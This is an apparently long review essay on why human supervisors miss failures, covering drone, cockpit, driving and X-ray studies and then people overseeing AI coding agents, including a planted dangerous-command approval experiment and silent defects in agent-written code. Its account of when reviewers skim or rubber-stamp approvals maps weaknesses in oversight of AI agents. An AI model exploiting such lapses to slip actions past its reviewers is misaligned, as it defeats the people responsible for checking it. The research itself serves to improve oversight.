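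Gouraud and colleagues calculated a less than 0.1 percent risk that they had missed a link between participants' attention and their trust ratings. They acknowledged that critics object to estimating this risk from the same data used to test for the link. The figure is also hard to believe, because the usual calculation gives a high risk for a result this far from significance (p = 0.51).

The participants were also beginners. Gouraud and colleagues point out that complacency may take longer to develop, and professional operators spend thousands of hours with their systems. Even the better autopilot failed five times in 50 minutes, so the experiment compared two unreliable autopilots and cannot show how supervisors' thoughts change after a system has worked reliably for three years.

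Trust could also have led participants to check the better autopilot less without making them daydream more. The researchers could have used their eye tracker to compare how often participants inspected the path chosen by each autopilot. Instead, they used it to compare participants' eyes during focus and mind-wandering.

### Blinks and missed clicks

Participants had smaller pupils and blinked more often when their minds had wandered, about 6.6 times a minute compared with 4.8 when they were focused. Gouraud and colleagues take the extra blinking as further evidence of decoupling, because blinks interrupt vision and briefly reduce activity in the brain's visual areas.

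If a blink hides the screen for a third of a second, the extra blinks would hide it for only about 0.6 seconds per minute. Blinking may be a sign that attention has shifted, but it can hardly be the reason that someone misses a failure. Blinks were also somewhat more frequent during mind-wandering in the manual and automated sessions of the first experiment, but the difference was not significant.

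Participants also rated the task as less demanding when they reported unrelated thoughts. Gouraud and colleagues suggest that these participants had stopped updating their picture of the task. They may instead have been putting less effort into it, or a quiet stretch may have both made the task easier and let their minds wander.

None of these measures shows that participants missed more when their minds wandered. To test that, the researchers looked at probes that came within ten seconds of an obstacle conflict. Each participant had only 13 such probes across both sessions, and none followed a failure to correct the autopilot. The researchers therefore had to use missed acknowledgements, which were also rare, at one or two per session. If these misses were evenly spread, only four or five in the whole experiment would have been close enough to a probe to count.

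The researchers found no significant link between unrelated thoughts and missed acknowledgements, but participants missed so few that a link would have been hard to detect. The researchers did report a difference for task-related thoughts, but they contradict themselves about its direction. In their statistics, participants missed fewer acknowledgements when they were thinking about something related to the task than when they were focused, but the researchers then discuss why such thoughts might go with more misses. They say they did not design the experiment to answer questions about performance.

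Their paragraph on performance also appears to swap the names of the two sessions. It gives an average of 23.4 errors detected in the "Safe" session, where the autopilot made only 5, and 4.6 in the "Risky" session, where it made 27. The accompanying success rates, 87 and 92 percent, make sense only if the labels are reversed, so that participants caught 87 percent of the worse autopilot's errors and 92 percent of the better one's.

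This result is only weak evidence against the complacency view, which predicts that people miss a larger share of failures when a system is more reliable. The participants had no second task, and people in the 1993 reliability experiment also caught nearly all the failures when they had nothing else to do. The failures were also easy to see, because an orange circle appeared around an obstacle when the drone came too close. And the difference between the sessions is small, since all 16 participants together missed only about six of the better autopilot's errors.

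### Long waits and long sessions

Participants in both drone experiments had something to do about every 45 seconds. Supervisors of reliable systems often wait much longer, and a wait may affect them differently from a long shift. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two effects in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*.

Twelve people supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes, with a short break halfway through. The screen showed the aircraft's altitude, speed, heading and flap position, which all fluctuated slightly. Occasionally, one of these readings changed by a larger amount for three seconds, and participants had to judge whether the autopilot was correct. It was correct if the reading moved in the same direction as the last large change, even if that change had been in a different reading. For example,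 if altitude had risen last, a rise in speed was correct and a fall was wrong.

The wait between changes ranged from 8 to 92 seconds. Short waits were common and long ones rare, so that the chance of a change did not rise as participants waited. The researchers assumed that people would disengage more during longer waits, and used the time since the start of the session to study declining vigilance.

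Participants responded more slowly after longer waits. The estimated slope implies a difference of about a quarter of a second between the shortest and longest waits. Accuracy was 90 percent and did not clearly depend on how long they waited.

However, the researchers removed the trials in which participants gave no response, about 10 percent of the total. Some of these may have been the most serious lapses, when participants did not notice the change at all. The experiment therefore shows that waiting had little effect on the judgements people made, but not whether it made them miss changes.

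The demands on memory, rather than disengagement, may also explain the slower responses. Participants had to remember the direction of the last change while they waited for the next one, and recalling it may take longer after 92 seconds than after 8. The researchers could have tested this by asking some participants to report only that a reading had changed.

Participants did not clearly become slower or less accurate over 90 minutes of monitoring, which is hard to reconcile with the depletion account. Ficarella and colleagues note that the break may have restored some of the participants' vigilance. The missing responses could also hide a decline, because people who had run out of resources might have stopped responding to some changes.

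In the last four seconds of longer waits, participants moved their eyes less and looked at each spot for slightly longer. As the session went on, they blinked more often and for longer, and looked at each spot for less time. Their eyelids also seemed to droop, although this result became uncertain when the researchers allowed the effect to vary from person to person.

These results suggest that a long wait and a long session affect people in different ways. The researchers did not use thought probes, so the results do not show that either effect was mind-wandering. Ficarella and colleagues say that the longer looks during waits could be consistent with mind-wandering. But in the drone experiments, mind-wandering was not significantly associated with how often people moved their eyes or how long they looked at each spot. In the reliability experiment, it was associated with more blinking,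 whereas Ficarella and colleagues found slightly fewer blinks during longer waits. Their participants may instead have been saving effort, or staring at one reading in case it changed.

The researchers also tested whether a computer could use these eye measurements to predict whether a participant's next response would be fast or slow. Its best predictions, from two to four seconds before a change, were right 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers had left out responses close to each person's typical speed, which should have made the task easier. A system that used these predictions to warn supervisors would be wrong nearly half the time.

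### What airline pilots were thinking about

The ONERA participants were mostly learning an unfamiliar task. Stephen Casner of NASA and Jonathan Schooler used a full-size Boeing 747 simulator to study professionals with thousands of hours of experience.

In *Thoughts in flight* (2014), the earlier of two studies, Casner and Schooler asked 18 airline pilots to fly an arrival into New York. The pilots could let the flight computer plan and carry out the whole descent, or enter each altitude and speed themselves. Every two minutes, the experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the task at hand, something else related to the flight (such as planning ahead), or something unrelated.

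When pilots used more automation, they thought less about the task at hand (27 percent of reports, against 50 percent with less automation) and more about the rest of the flight (56 against 29 percent). Unrelated thoughts were about equally common, at 18 percent with more automation and 21 percent with less. The pilots seem to have planned ahead with much of the attention that automation freed.

The comparison of unrelated thoughts between the two levels of automation is imprecise because pilots chose the level themselves and rarely chose the lower one. Only 24 of the 144 reports came from the lower level, and five of those described unrelated thoughts.

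A stronger pattern was that pilots daydreamed more often when they had nothing to do. Unrelated thoughts made up 25 percent of reports when neither pilot was operating the automation, compared with 2 percent when one of them was. The figure was 21 percent when the aircraft was on course to meet its assigned altitude and speed, and 7 percent when it was missing them.

If daydreaming had been the main reason pilots missed their targets, missed targets would have been associated with more daydreaming, not less. More likely, pilots stopped daydreaming once they noticed a problem. This is reassuring about problems pilots notice, but it does not show what happens with problems they overlook while daydreaming.

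In most airline cockpits, one pilot flies while the other monitors, and the monitoring pilot must call out as the aircraft approaches each assigned altitude. In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) recorded whether 16 pilots in the monitoring role made these callouts. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying experience, but they missed 35 of 142 callouts (25 percent). When asked what they were thinking about, they reported unrelated thoughts 36 percent of the time.

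Pilots made 82 percent of callouts when they were only monitoring, but 42 percent when they were talking or operating equipment as a callout came due. They reported daydreaming on 10 percent of probes while doing this other work, compared with 43 percent otherwise. A second task therefore reduced mind-wandering but did not improve monitoring, because it took up attention needed for monitoring.

Daydreaming was associated with more missed callouts during the arrival and fewer during the approach to the airport. During the arrival, when pilots always had another altitude to watch for, they made 68 percent of callouts before reporting unrelated thoughts at the next probe and 91 percent before reporting that they were on task. During the approach, they made 92 percent before reporting unrelated thoughts and 70 percent before reporting that they were on task.

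Casner and Schooler attribute the reversal to breaks in the approach. A pilot who had just called out an altitude often had to wait for air traffic control to assign the next one, and could safely think about something else. The arrival had few such breaks, so daydreams were more likely to overlap with a callout. Across both phases, pilots reported unrelated thoughts at 43 percent of probes during breaks, compared with about 30 percent when a callout was coming up. They seem to have had some control over when their minds wandered, but not enough to prevent it every time a callout was coming up.

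Pilots' answers to probes before a callout did not predict whether they would make it, perhaps because the probes reminded them to watch the altitude. The evidence therefore comes from probes after the callout, when how it had gone could have affected what pilots were thinking about. This is the most natural explanation of the approach results, in which pilots relaxed after a successful callout. It is harder to see why missing a callout during the arrival would make pilots daydream, so the arrival results are better evidence that daydreaming causes misses.

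Casner and Schooler also counted how many of the 35 missed callouts they could associate with each cause:

| Cause | Missed callouts |
|---|---|
| Other work only | 9 |
| Unrelated thoughts only | 8 |
| Both | 6 |
| Depletion | 0 |
| Unexplained | 12 |

Misses were more closely linked to other work than to daydreaming, although the counts were similar, at 15 and 14. Pilots were doing other work at only 19 percent of callouts, so about 7 of the 35 misses would have coincided with it by chance, roughly half the actual number. They reported unrelated thoughts at 36 percent of all probes, so about 13 misses would have been next to such a report by chance, close to the actual 14.

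Daydreaming may still have been harmful. The researchers could see what pilots were doing at the moment of a callout, but learned what they were thinking only from a probe up to two minutes away, which would hide much of any real effect. The count cannot show how many callouts pilots missed because they were daydreaming.

The zero for depletion is not strong evidence either. Casner and Schooler based it on pilots doing no worse on the third callout of a flight segment than on the first. The segments averaged only 16.5 minutes. There were also fewer than 50 callouts at each position, so a decline of 10 percentage points, about the size Mackworth found in the first half-hour, could easily have gone unnoticed. Other work often interrupted the pilots' monitoring too, which may have prevented a decline.

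Mind-wandering did not increase during these segments. Casner and Schooler suggest that experienced pilots already know how rarely a flight needs their attention, so their minds can wander from the start. Gouraud and colleagues suggest that their own participants took longer because they first had to learn that the autopilot worked. Trust could plausibly affect mind-wandering in this way, but the difference in timing is weak evidence for it, because participants in the drone experiment also showed no increase in the first 20 minutes and the pilots' segments ended before then.

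The amount of automation the other pilot used made no significant difference to the monitoring pilots' thoughts. They reported unrelated thoughts at 33% of probes (34 of 102) when the other pilot used the most automation available, and at 37% (80 of 216) when the other pilot flew by hand.

The pilots' role may have mattered more. Casner and Schooler compared pilots officially in charge of flying with those assigned to monitor, during periods when the automation was flying the aircraft and both were mostly watching it. The pilots in charge of flying reported unrelated thoughts at 21 percent of probes, compared with 41 percent for the monitoring pilots. The researchers suggest that the monitoring role makes pilots feel less involved, which resembles the loss of agency that Gouraud and colleagues proposed.

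The size of this difference is uncertain, because the paper gives two counts for what seems to be the same situation. Pilots monitoring the highest level of automation reported unrelated thoughts at 41 of 101 probes in the comparison of roles, but at 34 of 102 in the comparison of automation levels. With the lower count, the rates would be 33 and 21 percent, a difference that might not be statistically significant.

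Gouraud's thesis also included a questionnaire about pilots' experience outside the simulator. Pilots whose minds wandered more in daily life tended to report more problems with their autopilots. Gouraud treated the results as descriptive because he had too few answers and the questionnaire needed to be more robust. Pilots who are more willing to admit to lapses might also report more mind-wandering and more autopilot problems, even if mind-wandering caused none of those problems.

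### Drivers of automated cars

Drivers of partially automated cars supervise automation as pilots do, but usually with less training and no colleague to help. *Underload on the Road*, a review of research on partially automated driving, describes a study that asked drivers about mind-wandering after the first five minutes of a drive and again in the last five. They reported more mind-wandering the second time, and their vigilance had declined. Mind-wandering also increased in the ONERA experiments, but two measurements cannot show whether it caused the drivers' loss of vigilance.

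The review also warns that drivers who know they will be asked about their thoughts may start to watch for daydreams. They would then daydream less than usual, or notice more of their daydreams. Either could affect how much mind-wandering appears to increase during a drive.

Drivers' minds often wander even without automation. In *Detecting and Quantifying Mind Wandering during Simulated Driving*, people drove a monotonous 20-minute stretch of motorway in a simulator twice a day for five days. They reported frequent mind-wandering when prompted by a tone, and the rate did not change significantly from day to day. A high rate in an automated car is therefore weak evidence that the automation caused it. Researchers need to compare it with the rate during manual driving on the same road, as Gouraud and colleagues did with the drone.

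Where drivers look may help to explain how mind-wandering leads them to miss things. *Driven to Distraction* (2024) reports an exploratory study in which 14 people took a simulated automated drive through New York. A published video compares the person who was most often focused with the one whose mind wandered most. At one junction, the focused person looked around widely and checked the traffic light ten times, while the mind-wandering person kept their gaze near the centre and checked the light once. Both followed the pedestrians with their eyes.

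These are two extreme cases, and the researchers described the study as a first step. But the second person's behaviour would be hard to classify from the gaze recording alone. A researcher who didn't know the person's thoughts might call it complacency, because the person rarely checked the light. If daydreaming does make people look around less, supervisors could miss a signal because they never looked at it, even if they perceived signals just as well when they did look.

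## What people miss when they oversee AI agents

Much of the research on people who oversee AI agents concerns programmers, whose agents write code and run commands on their computers. Programming suits experiments because researchers can plant a fault in a command or a piece of code and count how many people catch it. People missed most of the faults in each of two such experiments published in 2026, one with approval requests and the other with finished code.

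### A dangerous command among routine requests

Anthropic's agent Claude Code can ask its user to approve a command before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which of their actions mattered. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

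Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) blocked the command. About 17 percent blocked it early in a session, compared with about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

The drop, which looks like a vigilance decrement, accounts for little of what the testers missed. Early in a session, 83 percent of them already let the command through, and the decline added only 12 percentage points to that. If the early rate had held throughout, about 179 testers would have blocked the command, 36 more than actually did, and the other 874 would still have approved it.

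Mind-wandering cannot explain all of the early misses either. Even people supervising a simulated drone at ONERA reported it at only about half of the probes. If half of the testers were daydreaming when the dangerous command appeared, and all of those approved it, another third of all testers would still have approved it with their minds on the task.

Complacency is a more natural explanation. Anyone who has used a coding agent for a few weeks has learned that its requests are nearly always harmless, and may start a new session already in the habit of approving them. This would explain why testers did badly from the start. To support this explanation, Anthropic would need to show that testers with more experience of agents, or more trust in them, approved the command more often.

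Some testers may not have recognised the danger. Anthropic's text describes them as professional testers, but the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes a chart caption that calls them "paid developers". The difference matters because someone who tests apps by clicking through them may never have learned which typed commands permanently delete files. Researchers could show testers the same command again, with a warning that it might be dangerous, to find out who could have caught it.

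The testers also had little to lose from a mistake, like the clerk with the invoices. Developers working on their own files have more reason to read. But people may take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, so the rate in ordinary work could be higher or lower than 13.6 percent.

### The drop from 17 to 5 percent

Each tester encountered only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who had answered 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start, since someone who reads every request answers fewer in the same time.

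Suppose half the testers were careful readers with a 30 percent chance of blocking the command at any point in the session, and half were clickers with a 4 percent chance. Early in the session, 17 percent of the whole group would block it. If 19 in 20 of the people who reached 50 requests were clickers, about 5 percent of those remaining would block it, even though nobody's attention had declined.

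Anthropic could check this by comparing testers who saw the command early with those who saw it late, including only testers who answered more than 50 requests. The late figure may also be imprecise. If 200 testers saw the command after 50 requests, only ten of them blocked it.

Even a real decline could have several causes. Testers may have tired of reading, or their minds may have wandered more. They may have come to trust the agent, or adopted the stricter criterion people tend to use when targets are rare. Distinguishing a stricter criterion from a loss of sensitivity requires knowing how often testers rejected harmless commands. If they rejected 3 percent of them early on and half a percent later, their sensitivity would have stayed at about 0.9, and they would only have become more reluctant to reject commands.

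Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the experiment to explain why an automated check would replace most approval requests by default, and poor human performance supports that decision. This doesn't make the count wrong, and 13.6 percent is so low that a modest bias would not change the conclusion that people performed poorly. But the company chose the setting and the kind of command, and both affect how many people notice.

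### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Anthropic reports that, in ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval. This suggests that they review some things more carefully than others. If they trusted the agent in everything, or paid no attention to anything, they would probably accept plans about as readily as permission requests.

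Concentrating on an agent's plans would be sensible because a bad plan can waste an hour of its work, while most commands are routine. Kurzban and colleagues' cost-benefit theory predicts that people would read the plan and skim the commands.

But the two percentages do not show how carefully anyone read. If 97 percent of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97 percent. Plans also give people more to disagree with. A developer may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, or because rejecting it is the usual way to ask for changes. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to plant equally serious errors in plans and commands at the same rate, then compare the share caught in each.

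Users' settings are better evidence that people choose not to check. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. Users started a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skips permission requests. People write such rules deliberately, not because their minds have wandered. They may trust the agent or find the requests annoying, but the settings do not show which.

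The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. Experienced users do so more often but intervene only a little more. This could be because trust grows with use, or because people who distrust agents give up on them early, so that the experienced users were more trusting from the start.

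In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about how closely they review the agent's code and its actions. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of everyone else. The difference was not significant.

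The 61 percent figure may be less worrying than it sounds. Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of action, and the figure includes developers who read every destructive command but approve web searches without close review. For single types, the share who often approved without close review ranged from 21 percent, for reading passwords and other sensitive files, to 36 percent, for using the internet or connected tools. People seem to take somewhat more care where a mistake would do more harm, which again suggests selective effort. The developers were also reporting their own habits, and may not know how closely they read.

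Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about other people's accidents may do less to make people careful than discovering an error of their own, as Parasuraman and Manzey's model implies.

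### Faults in finished code

A user answering an approval request has to judge only the one action it names, whereas someone reviewing finished code must first work out what could be wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) followed people step by step as they did this.

The study's 36 participants, mostly intermediate programmers, used a coding agent to complete six short Python programming tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with an error that made the automatic checks fail, and one with a silent defect, an error the checks missed. Participants had to pass the checks to finish a task, but they were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

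In one task, the agent had to calculate a gym member's total charges minus refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Running the example again would not reveal the error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. A participant could also find the error by reading the code.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable result (39 percent). The other 43 attempts ended at different points:

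| How far the participant got | Round 1 | Round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Made only generic checks | 14 | 9 | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Produced revealing evidence but did not recognise it | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| All failures | 26 | 17 | 43 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, participants never tested anything specific to the task. Most of them did something beyond the required check, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. One participant said of seeing the tests and the required check pass, "I assumed the solution was correct." This is close to automation bias. Another said that the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem worth more effort, which fits the view that people weigh the effort of checking. Others may have wanted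 to check properly but not known what to test.

The five who tested for a different problem were evidently thinking about how the code could fail. They picked a plausible risk but the wrong one, and that mistake is hard to blame on trust or daydreaming.

The next five had the evidence on the screen but did not recognise it. These failures fit the decoupling hypothesis best. However, expectation could also explain them, as it could in Manzey and colleagues' life-support experiment, and some participants may have misunderstood what the correct result should be.

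The last four noticed the defect, so none of the theories about attention explains why they failed to correct it.

### How much depended on the defect

Participants resolved some defects far more often than others. Nine of 12 people resolved the defect that made a program ignore refunds. Only one of 12 resolved a defect in a program that combined overlapping gym classes, which made it also merge classes when one started just as the other ended. The two defects were given to different people at different points in the session, but attention alone could hardly explain such a large gap.

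Nearly all participants missed the defect in the task with the overlapping classes, probably because few people think of testing two classes that share an exact boundary. A lack of effort does not explain the miss, since they spent an average of 8.7 minutes on that task and 6.1 on the one with the refunds.

More skilled programmers also resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these rates are rough, but the trend was significant. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Being able to read code seems to help people find faults more than experience with agents does, as Bainbridge would have expected.

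The participants had little idea which defects they had missed. In 34 of the 43 failures (79 percent), they rated their confidence that the program met all its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect. Participants would feel confident whether they had daydreamed without noticing, trusted the passing check or not known enough to doubt it, so their confidence is not evidence for one explanation over the others.

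Participants had a better idea of how carefully they had worked. The sixteen who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the task where they succeeded. If people usually know when they have checked less, some of the neglect is probably deliberate. But participants gave these ratings after finishing, and someone who has just found an error has good reason to think they were thorough.

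Time spent on a task is similarly hard to interpret. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The extra time may have gone to careful checking, to repairing the code, or both, and only participants who had noticed a defect needed to make repairs.

Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded eye movements, using smart glasses. Across all participants, those who resolved a defect looked at fewer spots per minute. But the 16 people who succeeded once and failed once looked at more spots per minute when they succeeded. In the interaction logs, the best sign of success was the share of time people spent not typing, which was 62 percent when they resolved a defect and 43 percent when they missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A manager who judged reviewers by how busy they looked could therefore pick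 the wrong ones.

### After people see a failure

Participants caught 28 percent of silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second. They were no more likely to make an additional check, which they did about 92 percent of the time in the first round and 91 percent in the second. The clearest gain was in recognising the defect, which rose from 31 to 54 percent of attempts.

Before the second round, the researchers showed participants how their first three programs had done. This may have made them more careful, as Bahner and colleagues found that people check an aid more thoroughly after experiencing its failures. But one participant described suspecting "a trap in the questions", and what people learn about how an experiment works may not carry over to a job where most code is fine. Practice with the tasks could also have helped.

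The improvement is harder to reconcile with the idea that checking wears people out, at least within a single session. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing agents degrades the abilities that oversight requires. This could still happen over months, as people get out of practice at writing code, but six short, varied tasks could not show it.

A visible failure seemed to help only briefly. When a silent defect came straight after a program that had failed its checks, participants resolved 12 of 24 (50 percent). When one correct program came in between, they resolved 1 of 11 (9 percent). Either complacency or mind-wandering could explain this result. A single success could be enough to restore people's trust, or a daydreaming participant could have come back to the task when the check failed and drifted off again during the next program.

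The result is also fragile. The 11 tasks came from only six people, and the main test barely reached significance (p = .046), though the result remained significant after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. The reported counts are also slightly inconsistent. An overall success rate of 40 percent for the 35 silent defects that came after a visible failure would mean 14 successes, but the counts of 12 and 1 add up to 13. With so few tasks, one more success in the smaller group would double its rate.

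Participants did no better overall when the silent defect came after the visible failure than when it came before (40 against 39 percent). This comparison is of limited use because everyone repeated the same order in the second round, so half of the defects in the "before" group still came after the first round's visible failure.

### How developers supervise agents at work

These experiments presented people with a fault and waited for them to react. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers about what they do at work. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative, and those who did mostly skimmed it. The developers put more effort into limiting what the agent could do, planning the work with it and reviewing the result.

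If so, these developers mostly avoid the kind of supervision studied in the classic vigilance experiments, where people's attention declined over a two-hour watch. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that developers didn't need to watch because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, though, and Anthropic now describes users leaving agents to run for hours on large tasks. Longer runs give developers more reason to watch but make watching more tedious.

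Some developers also found it hard to do anything useful when they saw an agent go wrong. One said that correcting it midway did not get it back on track, so they had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. This makes watching less useful, because if a developer will have to restart anyway, noticing the mistake early saves only the time the agent would have spent finishing.

The developers used shortcuts when they reviewed finished work. They treated a sensible plan as a sign that the agent had followed it, and passing tests as a sign that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries for anything odd, and tended to trust the agent when they didn't know the subject. With these habits, they would have missed many of Dissanayake and colleagues' silent defects, because all the defective programs passed their tests.

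Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. This fairly describes why people use them, but whether a shortcut is justified depends on how often it fails and how serious the consequences are. The developers seemed to take this into account. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

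Twelve of the 17 worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did, and all 17 were describing their own behaviour. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) combined a survey with observations of 13 experienced developers at work on their own tasks. It found that professionals keep control of their agents rather than accepting whatever code they produce. Developers may be more careful with a researcher watching, but the findings are also compatible with those from the interviews, because someone can direct an agent closely and still approve its commands without reading them.

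Passi and Singh (2026) drew on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory for *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer for the research institute Data & Society. They argue that supervisors need to know what the system can do, see enough of what it is doing, be able to change it, and intervene in time. Poor attention would mainly make it harder to see what the system is doing and to intervene in time. A biologist who watches every step but does not know the agent's weaknesses could still accept a bad analysis.

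### Whether checking is too much work

Supervising agents seems to be tiring even for people who are glad to have them. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83 percent of developers said agents reduced their workload, but 63 percent rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The most demanding activity was understanding and reviewing code they had not written. More than two-thirds agreed that reading line by line could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce.

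*When Help Hurts* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied the strain of checking an AI assistant's work in a laboratory experiment with 60 people and three Python tasks. With the assistant, participants worked faster, made fewer errors and reported a lower workload. But their stress and fatigue increased over the tasks, and the researchers attributed part of the increase to what they call verification load, which they estimated from signs such as failed runs, rewritten code, pauses and switches between activities.

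This somewhat supports the effort view, but the index rises with difficulty as well as with careful checking. A participant whose program keeps failing will score highly and probably feel stressed, whether or not checking tires them. Pauses are ambiguous too, since Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent more time away from the keyboard when they caught a defect. A rise in fatigue also doesn't by itself show that tired people miss more faults.

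*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help increased people's workload when they had to understand existing code, whatever their level of experience. The paper attributes this to people still having to understand the code themselves while also comparing the AI's explanation with their own. The result may differ from Fan and colleagues' because an assistant that writes code takes over work that people would otherwise do, while one that explains code still leaves them to read it.

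Managing the agent may therefore act as a second task, like those in the 1993 reliability experiment. If so, developers could miss faults because they are busy managing the agent, even when they aren't daydreaming and don't trust it too much.

### What the supervisors were thinking

Neither Anthropic nor Dissanayake and colleagues used thought probes, and no published study seems to have interrupted people overseeing AI agents to ask what they were thinking about. The closest evidence comes from the ONERA experiments and the airline pilots Casner and Schooler studied.

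Interviews give a few hints. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users about times when they had accepted its output without much checking. One described deciding to leave the work to the system after seeing it do a good job, which sounds like complacency. Another knew they were checking too little and called it "more of a discipline problem". A third said they might not realise how little thought they were giving to the task when they were very busy. One person watched YouTube while the agent worked. These accounts rely on memory, so they would leave out any lapses that people never noticed.

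*When AI works, employees worry* describes how some employees keep thinking about work they have handed to AI, wondering whether it contains hidden errors or will need correcting later. This is almost the opposite of mind-wandering. An employee might do it at dinner or while reviewing a different agent's code. During the review, a probe would record a thought about work, but the employee could still miss a fault in the code.

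Recordings of behaviour cannot show whether people are paying attention. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) recorded the screens of ten developers working with a coding agent, and warns that an active window, a moving cursor or scrolling does not prove attention. People can read without touching the mouse, or leave a window open and look elsewhere. Approvals are just as ambiguous, because a developer may click "approve" after reading a command and judging it safe, or without reading it.

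Researchers could separate these cases by asking people, just after they approve a planted fault, what they were thinking about and what they approved. People who had been thinking about the task and could repeat the command had read it, so they must have misjudged it or trusted the agent to know better. People who had been thinking about the task but could not repeat the command had probably chosen to skim, perhaps to save effort. If most of those who could not repeat the command, but far fewer of those who could, had been thinking about something unrelated, that would be the first direct evidence that mind-wandering makes people miss what AI agents do.

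## What each view implies for work design and law

An employer whose supervisors miss too many faults can let them rest, give them more to do or show them fewer things to check. Any of these may fail if it treats the wrong cause. For example, a well-rested supervisor who trusts the system completely still has no reason to check its log.

### Breaks and rotation

If monitoring a system for a long time uses up mental resources, as the depletion account holds, breaks should restore them. Breaks should also help if they renew people's control over their attention or their willingness to make an effort. But they should do little about complacency, because people come back from a break trusting the system as much as before.

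EU aviation law already limits how long some workers can monitor a screen without a break. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), people who screen cabin baggage by X-ray should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a stretch, then stop for at least 10. They can do another job at the checkpoint during that time, such as searching bags by hand, so the rule allows rotation as well as rest.

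Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, tested longer sessions with 71 professional screeners in a laboratory. They inspected images for an hour, some with a 10-minute break every 20 minutes and the others without breaks. Breaks had no detectable effect on how well screeners found prohibited items, and those without breaks got no worse over the hour, though they reported more distress. However, at least one image in eight contained a threat, so the screeners never waited long for one to appear.

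Buser then ran a four-month study at an airport, where 22 screeners could work for up to an hour in a room away from the checkpoint and stop whenever they felt tired. On average, they stopped after about 35 minutes. The share of test threats they caught fell during a session only when they inspected many images per minute. The published coefficient for this result has the wrong sign, which is probably a misprint. Meuter and Lacherez had earlier found the same pattern at another airport, with a drop of 2 percentage points in sessions of up to 30 minutes.

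Tired screeners could stop, so the data for later minutes come mostly from sessions that were going well. This makes long sessions look safer than they may be. Buser suggests that airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes, but the study supports this better for screeners who are free to stop early than for those on a fixed shift.

Screeners worked faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search as a session went on. Buser attributes this to a stricter criterion for sending a bag, not a loss of sensitivity. If so, a break would help only by making screeners more willing to send bags for a search.

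Breaks under the 20-minute rule can take screeners away from the images for a third of their time. They would also have done little to help the testers in Anthropic's approval experiment, who let through about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, still recommends limits on this kind of work. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a maximum workload per shift, rotation between tasks, and "cool-down" periods for people who make high-stakes or distressing decisions. It does not specify how long people should work before a break, and the airport studies suggest that this depends on the pace of the work.

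### Giving supervisors more to do

If people daydream because a task leaves them idle, involving them more should help. In the first ONERA drone experiment, mind-wandering increased only when the autopilot chose the route, although participants clicked about equally often in both conditions. Making decisions therefore seems to matter more than clicking, so requiring supervisors to press a button every few minutes to show they are awake would probably achieve little.

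Unrelated work can make monitoring worse. Casner and Schooler's pilots daydreamed less when they had other work to do, but missed more callouts. The complacency view predicts this, because people who trust the automation shift their attention to other tasks. The EDPS checklist accordingly says people should have no other tasks while they oversee a system.

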